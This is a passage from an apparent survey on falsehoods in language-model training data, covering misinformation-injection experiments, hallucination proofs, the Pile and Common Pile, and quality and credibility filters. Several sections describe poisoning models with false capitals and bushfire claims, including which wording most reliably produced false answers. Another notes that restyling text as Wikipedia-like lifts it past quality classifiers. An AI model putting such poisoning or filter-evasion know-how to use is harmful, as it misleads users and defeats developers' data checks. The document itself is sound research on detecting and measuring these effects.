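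Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, examined what a model does with a falsehood after learning it. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that gave false capitals for certain countries, such as Berlin for France. Each falsehood appeared in 1,000 statements. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same text with the true capitals, to separate the effect of the false content from that of extra training.

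When Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of the true and the false capital, the models trained on false statements gave the false one the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then used the same models in a guessing game that neither version of the training text mentioned. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program prompts the model with seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers.

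| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False city picked after true / false training | Correct city picked after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

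The false statements almost completely changed the direct answers but affected the game much less. For Gemma, the program picked the correct city 26.4 percentage points less often, but only 10.3 of those points went to the false capital. The rest went to cities that the false statements had not named for that country, probably because the model's answers had become a mixture that fitted neither capital. In a separate run with half the dose, some facts passed the direct test even though the game results still shifted towards the false capital. A researcher who only asked direct questions would therefore overestimate the effect in some cases and miss it in others.

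Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. One group of models trained on text in which 100 passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. One comparison group received corrected versions of the posts, and another received unrelated text.

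The researchers asked each group of models for 36 short accounts of the fires, and most of the requests did not mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 accounts from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 for the corrected posts and 1 for the unrelated text. The result varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 accounts to 8 of 12. Only 7 of the 15 false accounts gave the number 183, and others gave numbers such as 13 or 133. To find out which part of the posts caused the false claims, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that combined the correct number, 24, with the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, although a fact-checking program that compared only figures would have passed them. Passages that combined the wrong number with the correct legal wording led to no false claims of arrests.

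Removing a falsehood after training was difficult in some of these experiments. One set of models gave the false capitals slightly more often after further training on text that left out the affected countries. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But in one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models then picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction. Models kept most of this ability when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to an ordinary corpus. These correction experiments involved few models and only three training runs per condition, so they are weak evidence that keeping falsehoods out is better than correcting them later.

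The doses also limit how far Tian and Rizoiu's results apply to pretraining. The share of false text in the bushfire experiment was 1,760 times the share that Alber and colleagues used, and the models were trained on it after their main training, with far less other text to dilute it. Because the comparison models differed only in the passages they were trained on, the experiments show that a false passage can cause a false answer, which TruthfulQA could not establish. But the experiments don't show how much of a model's ordinary error comes from the false pages in its corpus.

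### Falsehoods that accurate text does not prevent

A model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus would still give many false answers. Some would be failures of skill, like GPT-3's mistakes in multiplication. Others would be invented details, such as a wrong birthday or a court case that never happened, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions a pretrained model must produce some hallucinations even if its training text contains no errors.

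Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Suppose a fifth of the lunch reports in a corpus describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in it. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, implies that about a fifth of any further reports people wrote would describe lunches missing from the corpus. A model that predicts well must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to missing lunches. But it has no way to distinguish the missing lunches that took place from the possible lunches that never happened, which vastly outnumber them. When the model reports a lunch that isn't in the corpus, the report is therefore almost certainly false.

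The formal result puts a lower limit on g, the share of false statements among the facts of this kind that the model generates:

g ≥ M − C − (3/δ) · r − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration, or how far the probabilities it gives to statements differ from how often such statements really occur. The ratio r is the number of true statements of this kind divided by the number of plausible false ones. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

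Suppose a corpus has a million lunch reports, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch mentioned only once. Suppose also that there are a million plausible false lunches for every true one. Then M is 0.2 and r is 0.000001. With δ set to 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore produce false reports at least 19% of the time. If its miscalibration were 0.1, this minimum would fall to about 9%.

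The proof assumes that the documents are accurate, independent samples, each with at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, given what the model has read, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fails if, for example, some people always eat the same lunch, because the model could learn the habit and guess correctly. The false statements must also greatly outnumber the true ones. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so with δ at 0.01 the third term is 0.82, and the formula gives no useful limit for birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) states more generally that hallucination is unavoidable if a model is calibrated and the share of facts missing from the corpus exceeds the error term. If the share is smaller, this proof doesn't settle whether hallucination can be avoided.

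Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that does cover birthdays and allows for questions and the answer "I don't know". They start from the simpler task of classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on that task, after small corrections. A model that can't recognise a true birthday will therefore also make up false ones. For 100 million training examples, of which 20 million give a birthday that appears only once, their formula implies that a calibrated model answers at least 18% of such questions falsely. Errors in the training text would probably add to this.

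Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained thousands of very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about films. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is one reason the share of false statements increased less than the share of facts that appeared once.

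Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that calibrated models must make errors and that post-training can reduce these errors by making a model less calibrated. They argue that post-training often fails to reduce them because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess.

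The proofs do not predict hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. Models make both kinds of mistake, but for other reasons. The proofs also do not cover the myths in TruthfulQA, because a corpus usually contains both the myth and the correction many times. So the objection does not weaken the case for removing popular falsehoods, but it implies that a model trained without them would still invent details about obscure people and events.

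Curation could make that problem worse. Developers usually delete duplicate pages, which can turn a fact that appeared five times into one that appears once. Miao and Kearns did the opposite, repeating a small part of the training examples while fine-tuning models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, an older type of model, showing 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current assistants, repetition at the end increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition can also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often, and that too much repetition may make it worse at tasks that require a general rule.

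## The Pile: a corpus assembled from chosen sources

Evans and colleagues pointed to the Pile when they proposed giving more weight to reliable kinds of text. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released this corpus publicly in January 2021 for training large language models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of text from 22 sources, about 97% of it in English. They chose the sources for diversity and quality, and don't mention checking whether the text was true.

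Most large models at the time learned mainly from Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues expected a mixture of smaller, better collections to give a model broader knowledge. They cited earlier findings that varied training text helped models cope with new material and that models learned a new subject from a fairly small amount of text about it.

### The sources and the reasons for them

| Source | Contents | Size (GiB) | Times read | Mixture weight |
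|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | 227.12 | 1 | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central | Full medical papers | 90.27 | 2 | 14.40% |
| Books3 | Published books | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 62.77 | 2 | 10.01% |
| ArXiv | Scientific preprints | 56.21 | 2 | 8.96% |
| GitHub | Computer code | 95.16 | 1 | 7.59% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51.15 | 1.5 | 6.12% |
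| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 32.20 | 2 | 5.13% |
| USPTO Backgrounds | Background sections of US patents | 22.90 | 2 | 3.65% |
| PubMed Abstracts | Summaries of medical papers | 19.26 | 2 | 3.07% |
| Wikipedia | English articles | 6.38 | 3 | 1.53% |
| Eleven others | See below | 60.80 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 9.36% |

The eleven smaller sources include books published before 1919, film subtitles, proceedings of the European Parliament, philosophy papers, computer-generated mathematics problems and emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud.

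Gao and colleagues mostly justified a source by the skill or subject it might teach. They added PubMed Central to help with medical uses, and arXiv for its mathematics and good writing. They hoped Stack Exchange would make models better at answering questions, and they included mathematics problems because language models were bad at mathematics. Patent backgrounds explain technical matters to readers without technical training, and books give a model practice with long passages and coherent stories. Gao and colleagues valued Wikipedia for its clean explanatory prose on many subjects. EleutherAI came closest to citing accuracy later, when Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) remarked in *Datasheet for the Pile* that Wikipedia could serve as a curated source for fact-checking.

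Many of these sources are probably more accurate than an average web page, but they also contain false statements. Court opinions repeat what witnesses claimed as well as what the judge concluded. PubMed's abstracts go back to 1946, so some recommend treatments that doctors have since abandoned. PubMed still lists the retracted 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and Gao and colleagues don't describe any step that removes retracted papers.

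EleutherAI collected the Pile's text between June and September 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it should contain very little text written by chatbots. A model trained only on the Pile also has no information about events or corrections after September 2020.

### Web pages and Reddit votes

Common Crawl publishes each page both in its original form and as extracted text. The extracted text often includes menus and footers, so Gao and colleagues used the original pages instead. They read samples of the output from several extraction programs and chose jusText, which discards more text than most of the others. The loss hardly mattered because they needed only a small part of the crawl. They divided the files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks, took 22 at random and kept the English pages.

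OpenWebText2 consists of web pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote them up or down. It draws on every link posted up to April 2020 but excludes addresses whose votes, added up across all posts, total less than three. Without duplicates, it contains about 17 million pages.

To filter Pile-CC, they then trained a classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages and favoured pages that resembled OpenWebText2. They kept about 24% of the pages to reach the size they wanted. Reddit votes thus selected the pages in OpenWebText2 directly and those in Pile-CC indirectly. Together these sources supply 28% of the training text.

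A vote on Reddit shows that somebody found a link interesting, funny or useful. Readers may vote for a satirical article because its false claims amuse them, and a threshold of three votes is low. Gao and colleagues also filtered other sources by popularity. They took code only from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, and up to three answers per Stack Exchange question, each with at least three upvotes. Votes on Stack Exchange are probably a better sign of accuracy, at least for programming, because readers can run the suggested code to see whether it works.

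Duplicates made up 28% of the OpenWebText2 pages and 26% of the Common Crawl pages. Gao and colleagues removed them within each source, but they lacked the computer memory to compare documents across the whole Pile. An article that was popular on Reddit could therefore appear in both sources.

The Pile's creators also considered several sources and left them out. Some were too small or had too little worthwhile English text. They rejected the US Congressional Record, which covers debates since 1800, because they found a large amount of extremely racist material in it. They left out fan fiction because other text was easier to obtain. They had already downloaded Literotica, a site for erotic stories, but dropped it partly because of its racial stereotypes. They don't cite inaccuracy as a reason for excluding any source. The Congressional Record may well accurately record what politicians said,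 even where the politicians were wrong.

### How the weights favour academic text

With repeats counted, training reads 1,254.20 GiB in total. Wikipedia's mixture weight is therefore:

6.38 GiB × 3 ≈ 19.13 GiB

19.13 GiB / 1,254.20 GiB ≈ 1.53%

If every source appeared once in the training data, Wikipedia's share would be 0.77%. Including it three times only doubles that share, because text in the collection appears about one and a half times on average.

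The five academic sources (PubMed Central, arXiv, PubMed Abstracts, PhilPapers and a set of research grant summaries) make up 27.11% of the training text. Court opinions add 6.12% and Wikipedia 1.53%, which brings academic, legal and reference text to 34.8%. Including patent backgrounds would raise that share to 38.4%. The two web sources make up 28.1%. Without the weights, the web sources would make up 35.1%, compared with 27.6% for academic, legal and reference text excluding patents.

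The Pile therefore does roughly what Evans and colleagues suggested. But Gao and colleagues gave academic text more weight because they felt it was the best they had. They report no tests of other weights, so we can't tell from their results how much of any improvement came from the weights and how much from the choice of sources.

### What the tests measured

Gao and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models of the same design, each on about 40 GB of text. They trained one on the Pile, one on unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl, and one on the English part of CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl.

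They measured prediction in bits per byte, which restates the loss so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect it:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average loss per token / ln 2)

Lower scores are better. The Pile has about 0.293 tokens per byte, so a score of 0.943 corresponds to a loss of 2.23 per token. A model would reach that loss if it gave every correct token a probability of about 11%. The same calculation gives 7% for the model trained on unfiltered pages and 4% for the one trained on CC-100.

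| Training text | Bits per byte on the Pile | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.943 | 5.59 | 50.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 1.128 | 11.75 | 43.8% |
| CC-100 | 1.329 | 8.27 | 49.7% |

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and a perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. LAMBADA asks a model for the last word of a passage from a novel.

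The model trained on the Pile had an advantage on two of these tests. One was the Pile's own test set, which comes from the same 22 sources as its training text, and the other was drawn from Wikipedia, which the Pile includes, although Gao and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the tests. On LAMBADA, it beat the CC-100 model by only 0.4 percentage points. Its gains were largest on specialised text such as arXiv papers, where it scored 0.79 bits per byte, compared with 1.26 for the model trained on unfiltered pages. On ordinary web pages, the scores were 1.00 and 1.03. This supports the claim that a model learns more kinds of writing from varied sources.

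More surprisingly, the model trained on CC-100 did worse on the Pile than the model trained on unfiltered web pages, even though CC-100 had been filtered to improve its quality. Its developers had trained a small language model on Wikipedia and discarded web pages that this model predicted very poorly or very well. The model trained on the remaining pages was behind on 21 of the 22 sources, all but film subtitles. The gap was especially wide for computer code, at 1.65 bits per byte against 0.93. Gao and colleagues suggest that the filter had removed too much of the variety in the crawl, and they advise others to filter Common Crawl with caution.

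Their explanation is plausible for code, which looks nothing like an encyclopedia article, but it fits the Wikipedia results less well. The CC-100 model did worse on the Pile's Wikipedia articles (1.18 against 1.03) but better on WikiText, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The developers of CC-100 had also removed duplicate paragraphs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. It still shows that text resembling a trusted source can be worse training material for some purposes than unfiltered text.

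Gao and colleagues also examined how the other sources differ from web pages. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. They fitted 16 topics to Pile-CC and measured how well those topics described the other sources. The fit was especially poor for GitHub, the philosophy papers and the European Parliament proceedings. When they compared the topics themselves, they found that programming, logic, physics and law were largely missing from the web pages. In another test, GPT-3, which was trained mostly on web pages and books, did relatively badly at predicting medical papers, arXiv papers and court opinions.

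All of these tests measure how well a model predicts text or how much the subjects of two collections overlap. A model can get a good score on medical abstracts by predicting outdated advice word for word. The larger GPT-Neo/J models, trained on the Pile, were less truthful on TruthfulQA than the smaller ones, so the choice of sources had not prevented imitative falsehoods. Whether it had reduced them is unknown, because finding out would require a comparison with matching models trained on ordinary web text.

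### Documenting troubling text instead of removing it

Gao and colleagues looked for offensive language. They planned to sort terms from a list of rude words into categories, but gave up because people misspell such words on purpose and because whether a word is offensive depends on context. They instead used profanity-checker, a program trained on lists of swear words and on Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity. They ran it only on English text because it flags the German word "die" ("the") as profane.

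The program flagged a smaller share of words as profane in the Pile as a whole than in its Common Crawl component, and most of the other sources also had a smaller share than Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues call this measure a rough proxy. They also counted which words appear together and found, for example, that "radical" often appears in the same sentence as "Muslim".

They published these findings and left the text in place. Their policy was to document troubling material rather than remove it, apart from the few sources they had excluded at the start. One reason was that the Pile was meant for general use, and text that is unsuitable for one application may be necessary for another. A program that detects racist abuse, for example, has to learn what racist abuse looks like.

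Gao and colleagues also argued that cleaning the training data would lead away from the best solution. A person can read a racist article, understand it and reject it. A model with the same ability could learn from dirtier data and use what it had learned to recognise what to avoid. They admitted that models could not yet do this, which is why they had excluded some sources.

Later work gives this argument some support. Joshi and colleagues found signs that models can distinguish truthful from untruthful writers, and post-training has reduced common misconceptions in their output. Removing text also has drawbacks. For example, filtering C4 with a word list deleted a large share of the pages in African American English.

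However, unlike a person, a model has no opportunity to reject what it reads during pretraining. It can learn to reject a claim only from patterns elsewhere in the corpus or from post-training. The models that Alber and colleagues trained on a slightly poisoned Pile did not learn this well enough to avoid harmful medical errors, so developers cannot assume that models will learn it on their own.

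Documentation can also help only with the problems it describes. The datasheet answers a standard list of questions, including one about errors. Biderman and colleagues list duplicates and noise from machine processing there, but not false claims. They say the Pile is too large for anyone to check that every text is what it purports to be. Asked whether the text might offend or upset readers, they answer "probably" for every source except GitHub and the mathematics problems. A developer who reads the datasheet learns where the text came from but not how much of it is false. The developer can use EleutherAI's code to leave out a whole source, but the documentation gives no way to find the false pages inside one.

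The policy is easier to defend for offensive text than for false text, because developers disagree about what is offensive and have different needs. Few developers want a model to state that coughing stops a heart attack, though many want it to be able to report that people believe this. Keeping the claim in the corpus serves both aims only if the text or later training identifies it as false.

### Books3 and consent

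Books3 holds 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and Biderman and colleagues describe nearly all of them as copyrighted. Gao and colleagues argued that EleutherAI's use of the books was "fair use", an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence and that courts apply case by case. They pointed out that the project was non-commercial and that the processed text served a different purpose from the original books.

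Twelve of the Pile's 22 sources met Gao and colleagues' strict standard for author consent to this kind of use, and those 12 supply about 46% of the training text. EleutherAI did not notify the people who wrote the rest or give them a way to withdraw. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports that the use of unlicensed material later led to takedowns of the Pile under US copyright law.

The dispute affects research on truthfulness because outsiders need access to a corpus to measure its errors or rerun an experiment on it. EleutherAI's announcement of *The Common Pile v0.1* says that lawsuits have had little effect on companies' choice of data but have made companies much less willing to describe it. Some company researchers told EleutherAI that lawsuits had kept them from publishing their work on training data.

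### The Common Pile and the Comma models

EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile in June 2025 as the successor to the Pile. It contains about 7.6 TB of text from 30 sources, all supposed to be in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. Licences that forbid commercial use did not qualify. The developers also rejected sources with doubtful licence information, since people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. They left out datasets written by language models because the legal status of that text is unsettled.

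The developers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with a Creative Commons licence notice. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They also selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels and used speech recognition to transcribe 1.1 million videos.

The filters then reduced 7,558 GB to 1,838 GB, and most of what they removed was computer code. They also removed text in other languages, toxic passages, near-duplicates, boilerplate and scanned pages with too many recognition errors, and replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. A quality classifier removed only the noisiest web pages. Removing badly scanned pages eliminates one cause of false text, but no filter checked whether claims were true.

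The licence requirement nevertheless produced a mixture with much more academic and reference text than the Pile:

| Kind of text | The Pile | Common Pile training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers and abstracts | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| General web pages | 28.1% | 8.7% |
| Books and textbooks | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia and related projects | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | 13.5% |
| Computer code | 7.6% | 13.0% |
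| Court opinions | 6.1% | 1.9% |

Scientists and Wikipedia editors often publish under open licences, but most websites and commercial publishers do not. Some of the shift also comes from the weights the developers chose.

Choosing sources by licence is a poor substitute for judging their accuracy. The small news collection includes the fact-checking sites Alt News, Factly and ZimFact, but also Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, because all of them use an open licence. News makes up only 0.04% of the mixture, so Tasnim's effect on a model is probably negligible, but the same rule applied to the larger sources. Public-domain books are usually old, and old books contain outdated science. The corpus also draws on about 330,000 independent wikis, which often describe fictional worlds in the style of an encyclopedia.

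To test the Common Pile, its developers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test, and it beat the Pile model in most. FineWeb, which consists of heavily filtered but unlicensed web pages, gave the best results overall. The Common Pile did best on school science questions and on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. It did worse than the Pile and FineWeb on several tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because it has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

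The developers then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained the first on one trillion tokens, and it outperformed models of similar size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of the tests. They trained the second on the same mixture twice over, and it was competitive with Llama 2. Both scored well below Qwen3 8B, a newer model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens.

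These tests cover knowledge, common sense and programming. They show that a developer can avoid unlicensed text without losing much performance at this scale, but they don't measure whether the Comma models repeat popular myths. TruthfulQA would be an unreliable test of that, because the Common Pile lists a multiple-choice version of it among the datasets in its training text, so a Comma model could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

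In its announcement, EleutherAI describes the release as a first step and promises larger versions. It also hopes to scan the text of old library books again with newer character recognition software, which would correct words the older software misread but leave the books' own mistakes in place.

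## Source reputation and text quality as stand-ins for truth

The third premise in the case for curation is that software can find falsehoods across an entire corpus. EleutherAI chose 22 sources for the Pile but had no way to pick out the false pages inside them. To find those pages, a developer needs a score for every page, or at least for every website. Common scores measure properties that are easier to compute than truth, so they help only if true text scores higher than false text.

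| Signal | What it measures | Why it might go along with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | Whether a page's wording is more typical of Wikipedia than of the web | Wikipedia's editors remove unsupported claims |
| Upvotes | How many readers liked a post or link | Readers may notice mistakes |
| Educational value | How well a page would suit a school lesson, in a language model's judgement | Teachers usually check their material |
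| Website rating | How reliable raters consider the publisher | Careful publishers tend to stay careful |
| Agreement with a reference text | Whether a trusted document supports or contradicts the page | The comparison concerns the claims themselves |

Of these methods, only comparison with a reference text checks the claims on a page. A program picks out a claim, searches a trusted collection for passages on the subject, and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. This takes far more computation per page than the other methods, and it fails where the reference is incomplete, outdated or wrong.

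### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure.

1. Developers choose a reference set of text that they consider good, and a sample of ordinary web pages.
2. A program turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording and subject.
3. The developers train a classifier on equal numbers of documents from the two sets, labelled by the set they came from.
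4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong to the reference set.
5. The developers keep the highest-scoring pages and discard the rest.

None of the labels records whether a document is true. An ideal classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. A kind of text that is three times as common in the reference set as on the web scores 0.75. Because the score depends on this ratio, a page can do well by being unlike ordinary web text as well as by resembling the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" such filters capture is close to similarity of style or subject. A false page written like an encyclopedia article should therefore score well, unless its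 vocabulary gives it away.

OpenAI filtered web pages this way for GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues did the same for the Pile. They also tried using the entire Pile as the reference set, but found the resulting filter less sensitive.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) used upvotes to choose part of the reference set for its corpus, DCLM. The set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each paired with its most upvoted answer. The developers trained fastText, a fast classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on this set. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the set consists mostly of instructions and question-and-answer text. As a result, the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as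 low quality because of their format, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025).

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered using a language model's ratings instead of the reference set. Llama 3 rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model was trained on 410,000 of these ratings to predict the score and tested on the other 50,000. It then scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in 6,000 hours of processor time. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

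Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint Llama's instructions in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026). A page earns points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and freedom from distracting material. The instructions include no criterion for whether the page is true. The small model reached an F1 score of 82% on the test pages, so it usually agreed with Llama about which pages were educational, but the score doesn't measure whether those pages were accurate.

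FineWeb-Edu is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among that model's training data, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the original instructions to other languages, adding only the name of the language. Other successors changed the criteria. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes separate scores for coherence, information value and educational quality, but none for accuracy. *MiniCPM4* (2025) assumes that text which improves a model's performance would also train a good classifier. This approach would favour accurate text only where the performance tests also favour it.

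### Changing the style but keeping the facts

If a classifier measured what a page teaches, rewriting the page in another style should hardly affect its score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages rose from 2 or lower to at least 3, which would have admitted them to the corpus. For example, one customer's notes on a chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76.

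The rewriting model probably altered some facts by mistake, so these figures are approximate. But average scores rose in all 26 subject areas, and two similar classifiers reacted more strongly on average. The original ratings are part of the problem. Students who applied the same instructions to 100 pages gave scores averaging 0.77 points lower than those from a version of Llama, although the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that propagandists could exploit this weakness to get their material past the filters.

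### A direct test against factuality

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a GPT-3-style filter favours reliable news. The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. Their reference set contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText, an open copy of OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit. The comparison set contained 240 million words from Common Crawl. The filter correctly identified which set new documents came from 91.7% of the time.

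They then scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets it rates low. The two groups had nearly the same distribution of scores, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.085). With this many articles, that result rules out a substantial difference, because the shares of reliable and unreliable articles passing any given threshold would differ by no more than about two percentage points.

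An article that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. Another, which scored 0.98, began with official statistics on American births and went on to suggest that the pandemic was a deception and that members of the global elite wanted to "cull the masses".

The filter's scores depended strongly on subject and style. Among 12,100 English exam essays, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. Essays about advertising averaged 0.74, while essays about travelling with a tour guide averaged 0.05. In opinion pieces from school newspapers, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

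The factuality test is limited because it used ratings of outlets, not individual articles, and some articles from low-rated outlets were probably accurate. The test also covered only news, and mainstream news makes up much of OpenWebText, so most news articles may resemble the reference set. A filter like this could still remove many falsehoods from the wider web by discarding spam, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test this.

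### What a website rating says about a page

Credibility ratings cover many sites whose claims fact-checkers have not examined. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists into a set of 2,672 websites, nearly all with known credibility problems. Google's database of fact-checks had entries for only 67 of them, or 2.5%. Half the sites are rated "mixed", meaning they publish some accurate reporting alongside misleading material. Loth and colleagues caution that a site missing from the list isn't necessarily reliable, and that a site's credibility can change.

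Experts have rated only a small part of the web. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CrediBench*, used Common Crawl to build monthly maps of websites and the links between them. The map for December 2024 has 45 million sites, while the largest set of expert scores they could use covers 11,520, or one for every 3,900 sites on the map. Rated sites tend to be prominent, so they probably supply a larger share of pages than of sites.

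Kondrup and colleagues tried to predict the missing scores from each site's text and links. They turned the text into an embedding and trained a graph neural network, a model that describes each site by the sites linked to it, directly or through others. A final model combined the two descriptions to predict a score between 0 and 1, which they compared with a summary of six expert ratings. The best version averaged its inputs over three months and had an average error of 0.107, about a third less than the 0.167 error from giving every site the average score. Text alone gave an error of 0.118, and links alone gave 0.128.

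They also trained models to classify 662,575 sites as reliable or unreliable, and the best was right 85% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the same answer. We can learn little about misinformation from this result, because about 650,000 of the labels came from lists of phishing sites, which impersonate banks and other businesses to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites for comparison. Fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation sites and their reliable counterparts. A model trained only on the misinformation labels was right 47.1% of the time on the full test, worse than always giving the same answer. A model trained on a similar number of ratings by Wikipedia editors reached 66.0%, so the small number of labels doesn't fully explain the failure. Spreading false news and stealing passwords are also largely separate activities. Google's service for detecting malware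 and phishing flagged only two of Loth and colleagues' 2,672 sites.

A different approach builds a site's rating from its articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites, with equal numbers that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low, medium and high in credibility. Llama 3.3 judged each article without being told the site's name. It compared the article with evidence from a Google search and looked for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. The researchers gave recent articles more weight:

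weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

One site in the study had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it made up 71% of the total weight. Llama misjudged that article, and the site received the wrong rating.

A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple thresholds, turned the weighted judgements into a rating. This rating matched Media Bias/Fact Check's for 88.4% of sites, or 83.4% without the weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, asked to rate sites from up to five articles each, matched for 58.9%. In a test on 60 sites that used only articles published after Llama 3.3's release, the method matched for 92%, so it did not depend on Llama having seen the articles in training. However, 60 sites is a small sample, and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings are themselves opinions.

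One of the method's errors shows why a site's rating is a poor guide to a single page. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News low credibility, but the method rated it highly credible because the dataset contained only one of its articles, which was factual and neutral. That rating was wrong for Fox News as a whole, but it would have been more useful than the official one to a developer deciding whether to keep the article. If a fifth of a site's pages are false, dropping the site removes four accurate pages for every false one. Keeping every page from a trusted site also keeps its occasional false ones.

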